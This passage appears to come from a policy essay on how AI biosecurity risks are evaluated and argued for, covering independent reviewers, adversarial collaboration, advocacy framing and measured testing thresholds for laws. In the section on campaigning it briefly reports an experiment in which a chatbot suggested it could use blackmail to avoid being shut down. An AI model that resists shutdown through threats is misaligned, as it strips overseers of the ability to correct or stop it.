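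Outside reviewers can judge what the public cannot see. They need access to the secret material and to a model without safeguards, which RAND's teams lacked. Somebody other than the developer should choose them. Having a different employer is not enough to make them independent, because reviewers from the small circle around Gryphon would probably have shared its assumptions.

Reviewers should publish their answers to a fixed set of questions and record any disagreements. In July 2023 Amodei could have asked the Senate subcommittee to appoint two people, one of them a known sceptic, to read the transcripts. They might have reported that the model answered a certain share of the questions accurately, and that they disagreed about how many of those answers a novice could have found online. Instead he offered senators private briefings. The officials he had already briefed were alarmed, but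 most of them probably could not judge what the model offered beyond a search engine.

In an adversarial collaboration, people who disagree design a test together and write down in advance what each expects and what would change their mind. Casagrande and Ouagrham-Gormley would have been a good pair for this in 2023. He expected chatbots to help more as they improved, and she thought a lack of tacit knowledge would still hold people back. They could have agreed on a harmless laboratory exercise and on how many successes would count against each view. The experts and forecasters surveyed before the laboratory trial all overestimated how many novices would succeed, and this is known only because Hong and colleagues recorded the predictions.

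This approach is slow, and opponents may settle on a compromise that tests neither view well. A sceptic who signs a secrecy agreement also gives up some freedom to criticise in public, so the agreement should specify in advance which conclusions each side may publish without permission. These measures can make a secret claim more credible, though never as credible as one that any critic can examine.

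### Whether careful warnings can change policy

Many campaigners think that caution of this kind loses political fights, and they can point to what people watch. Drew Spartz, who makes videos about AI safety, told an audience in Berkeley that one of his videos flopped until he replaced "blackmail" with "murder" in the title. It then got 10 million views. The video was about an Anthropic experiment in which a chatbot suggested that it could resort to blackmail to avoid a shutdown, and "murder" came from a detail in Anthropic's paper. In 2023 the headline that called bioterrorism "horrifyingly easy" spread much more widely than Oliver Crook's remark that AI tools were "some way off".

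Opponents of regulation did not hedge either. The coalition that wrote to Newsom called the harms "entirely theoretical", and an advocate who answers with a range from 10% to 50% may seem to partly agree. LeClerc's students took fewer precautions when they saw a small probability, and a busy legislator could reasonably do the same.

The evidence about attention is weaker than it looks. Spartz compared one video with itself before and after a single change, which is a reasonable test of a title, but more views don't necessarily mean more votes. ControlAI, a British campaign group, got just over 8,000 views for all the videos on its own YouTube channel in 2025 and 2026, and 1.6 million for one paid collaboration with an established creator. Its choice of partner probably mattered more than its choice of words. Jeffrey Ladish, who runs the non-profit Palisade Research, told the same Berkeley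 audience that strangers start listening when he says, "I think we might all die," which is alarming but still expresses uncertainty.

An advocate can also express urgency by proposing a law that requires developers to test each leading model in an agreed way, and to add safeguards or delay the release if the result passes a set threshold. The advocate does not have to claim that any model will pass it. The law is urgent because preparation takes time. The laboratory trial of mid-2025 models lasted eight weeks, and its results appeared in 2026, when newer models were already in use. Officials who wait for proof of danger before designing the test will be measuring the previous generation of models.

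How well such a rule protects people depends on the test. Suppose there is a 30% chance that a new model raises novices' laboratory success from 5% to 15%, and a 70% chance that it adds nothing. If the rule applies only when a trial finds a significant increase, the chance that the model is dangerous and the rule misses it is about 6% with 140 people in each group, and about 14% with groups the size of those in the trial by Hong and colleagues. Legislators could instead require safeguards unless the trial rules out a ten-point rise, as Anthropic did when it protected Opus 4 because it could not rule out the danger. The chance of missing a dangerous model would then be less than 1%. With 140 people in each group, the rule would impose unnecessary safeguards on only a few per cent of harmless models.

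Testing an open model after its release is too late. NTIA wanted the government to track the lag between closed and open models, and from that lag officials would know how long they have to run the test on a closed model first.

Trump's order of June 2026 is some evidence that politicians respond to measured results, since it uses a test of how well a model can hack to decide which models it covers. But the scheme is voluntary, and officials acted only after a dangerous model existed. SB 1047 was also largely a testing bill, and it failed even though some of its supporters had worded their forecasts carefully. Newsom's demand for empirical evidence suggests that a bill with a measured trigger would have answered one of his objections, but not the others.

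The campaigners are probably right that careful claims get less attention, and attention matters when an issue is new. By the end of 2023, however, senators were holding forums on AI, the president had issued an order on it, and more than half of American adults were more concerned than excited about it. Advocates then needed to persuade people who could check their claims, and the bold claims gave those people something to refute. Campaigners can still describe a pandemic vividly, because the scale of the harm is not in dispute. The exaggeration in 2023 was mostly about how likely chatbots were to cause a pandemic and how soon.

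A measured trigger also shifts the disagreement to the more useful question of where to set the threshold. Someone who thinks that almost nobody wants to start an epidemic will want it far above ten points, while someone who fears a single determined attacker will want it far below. No trial can settle which of them is right, but legislators can choose a number before the result is known.
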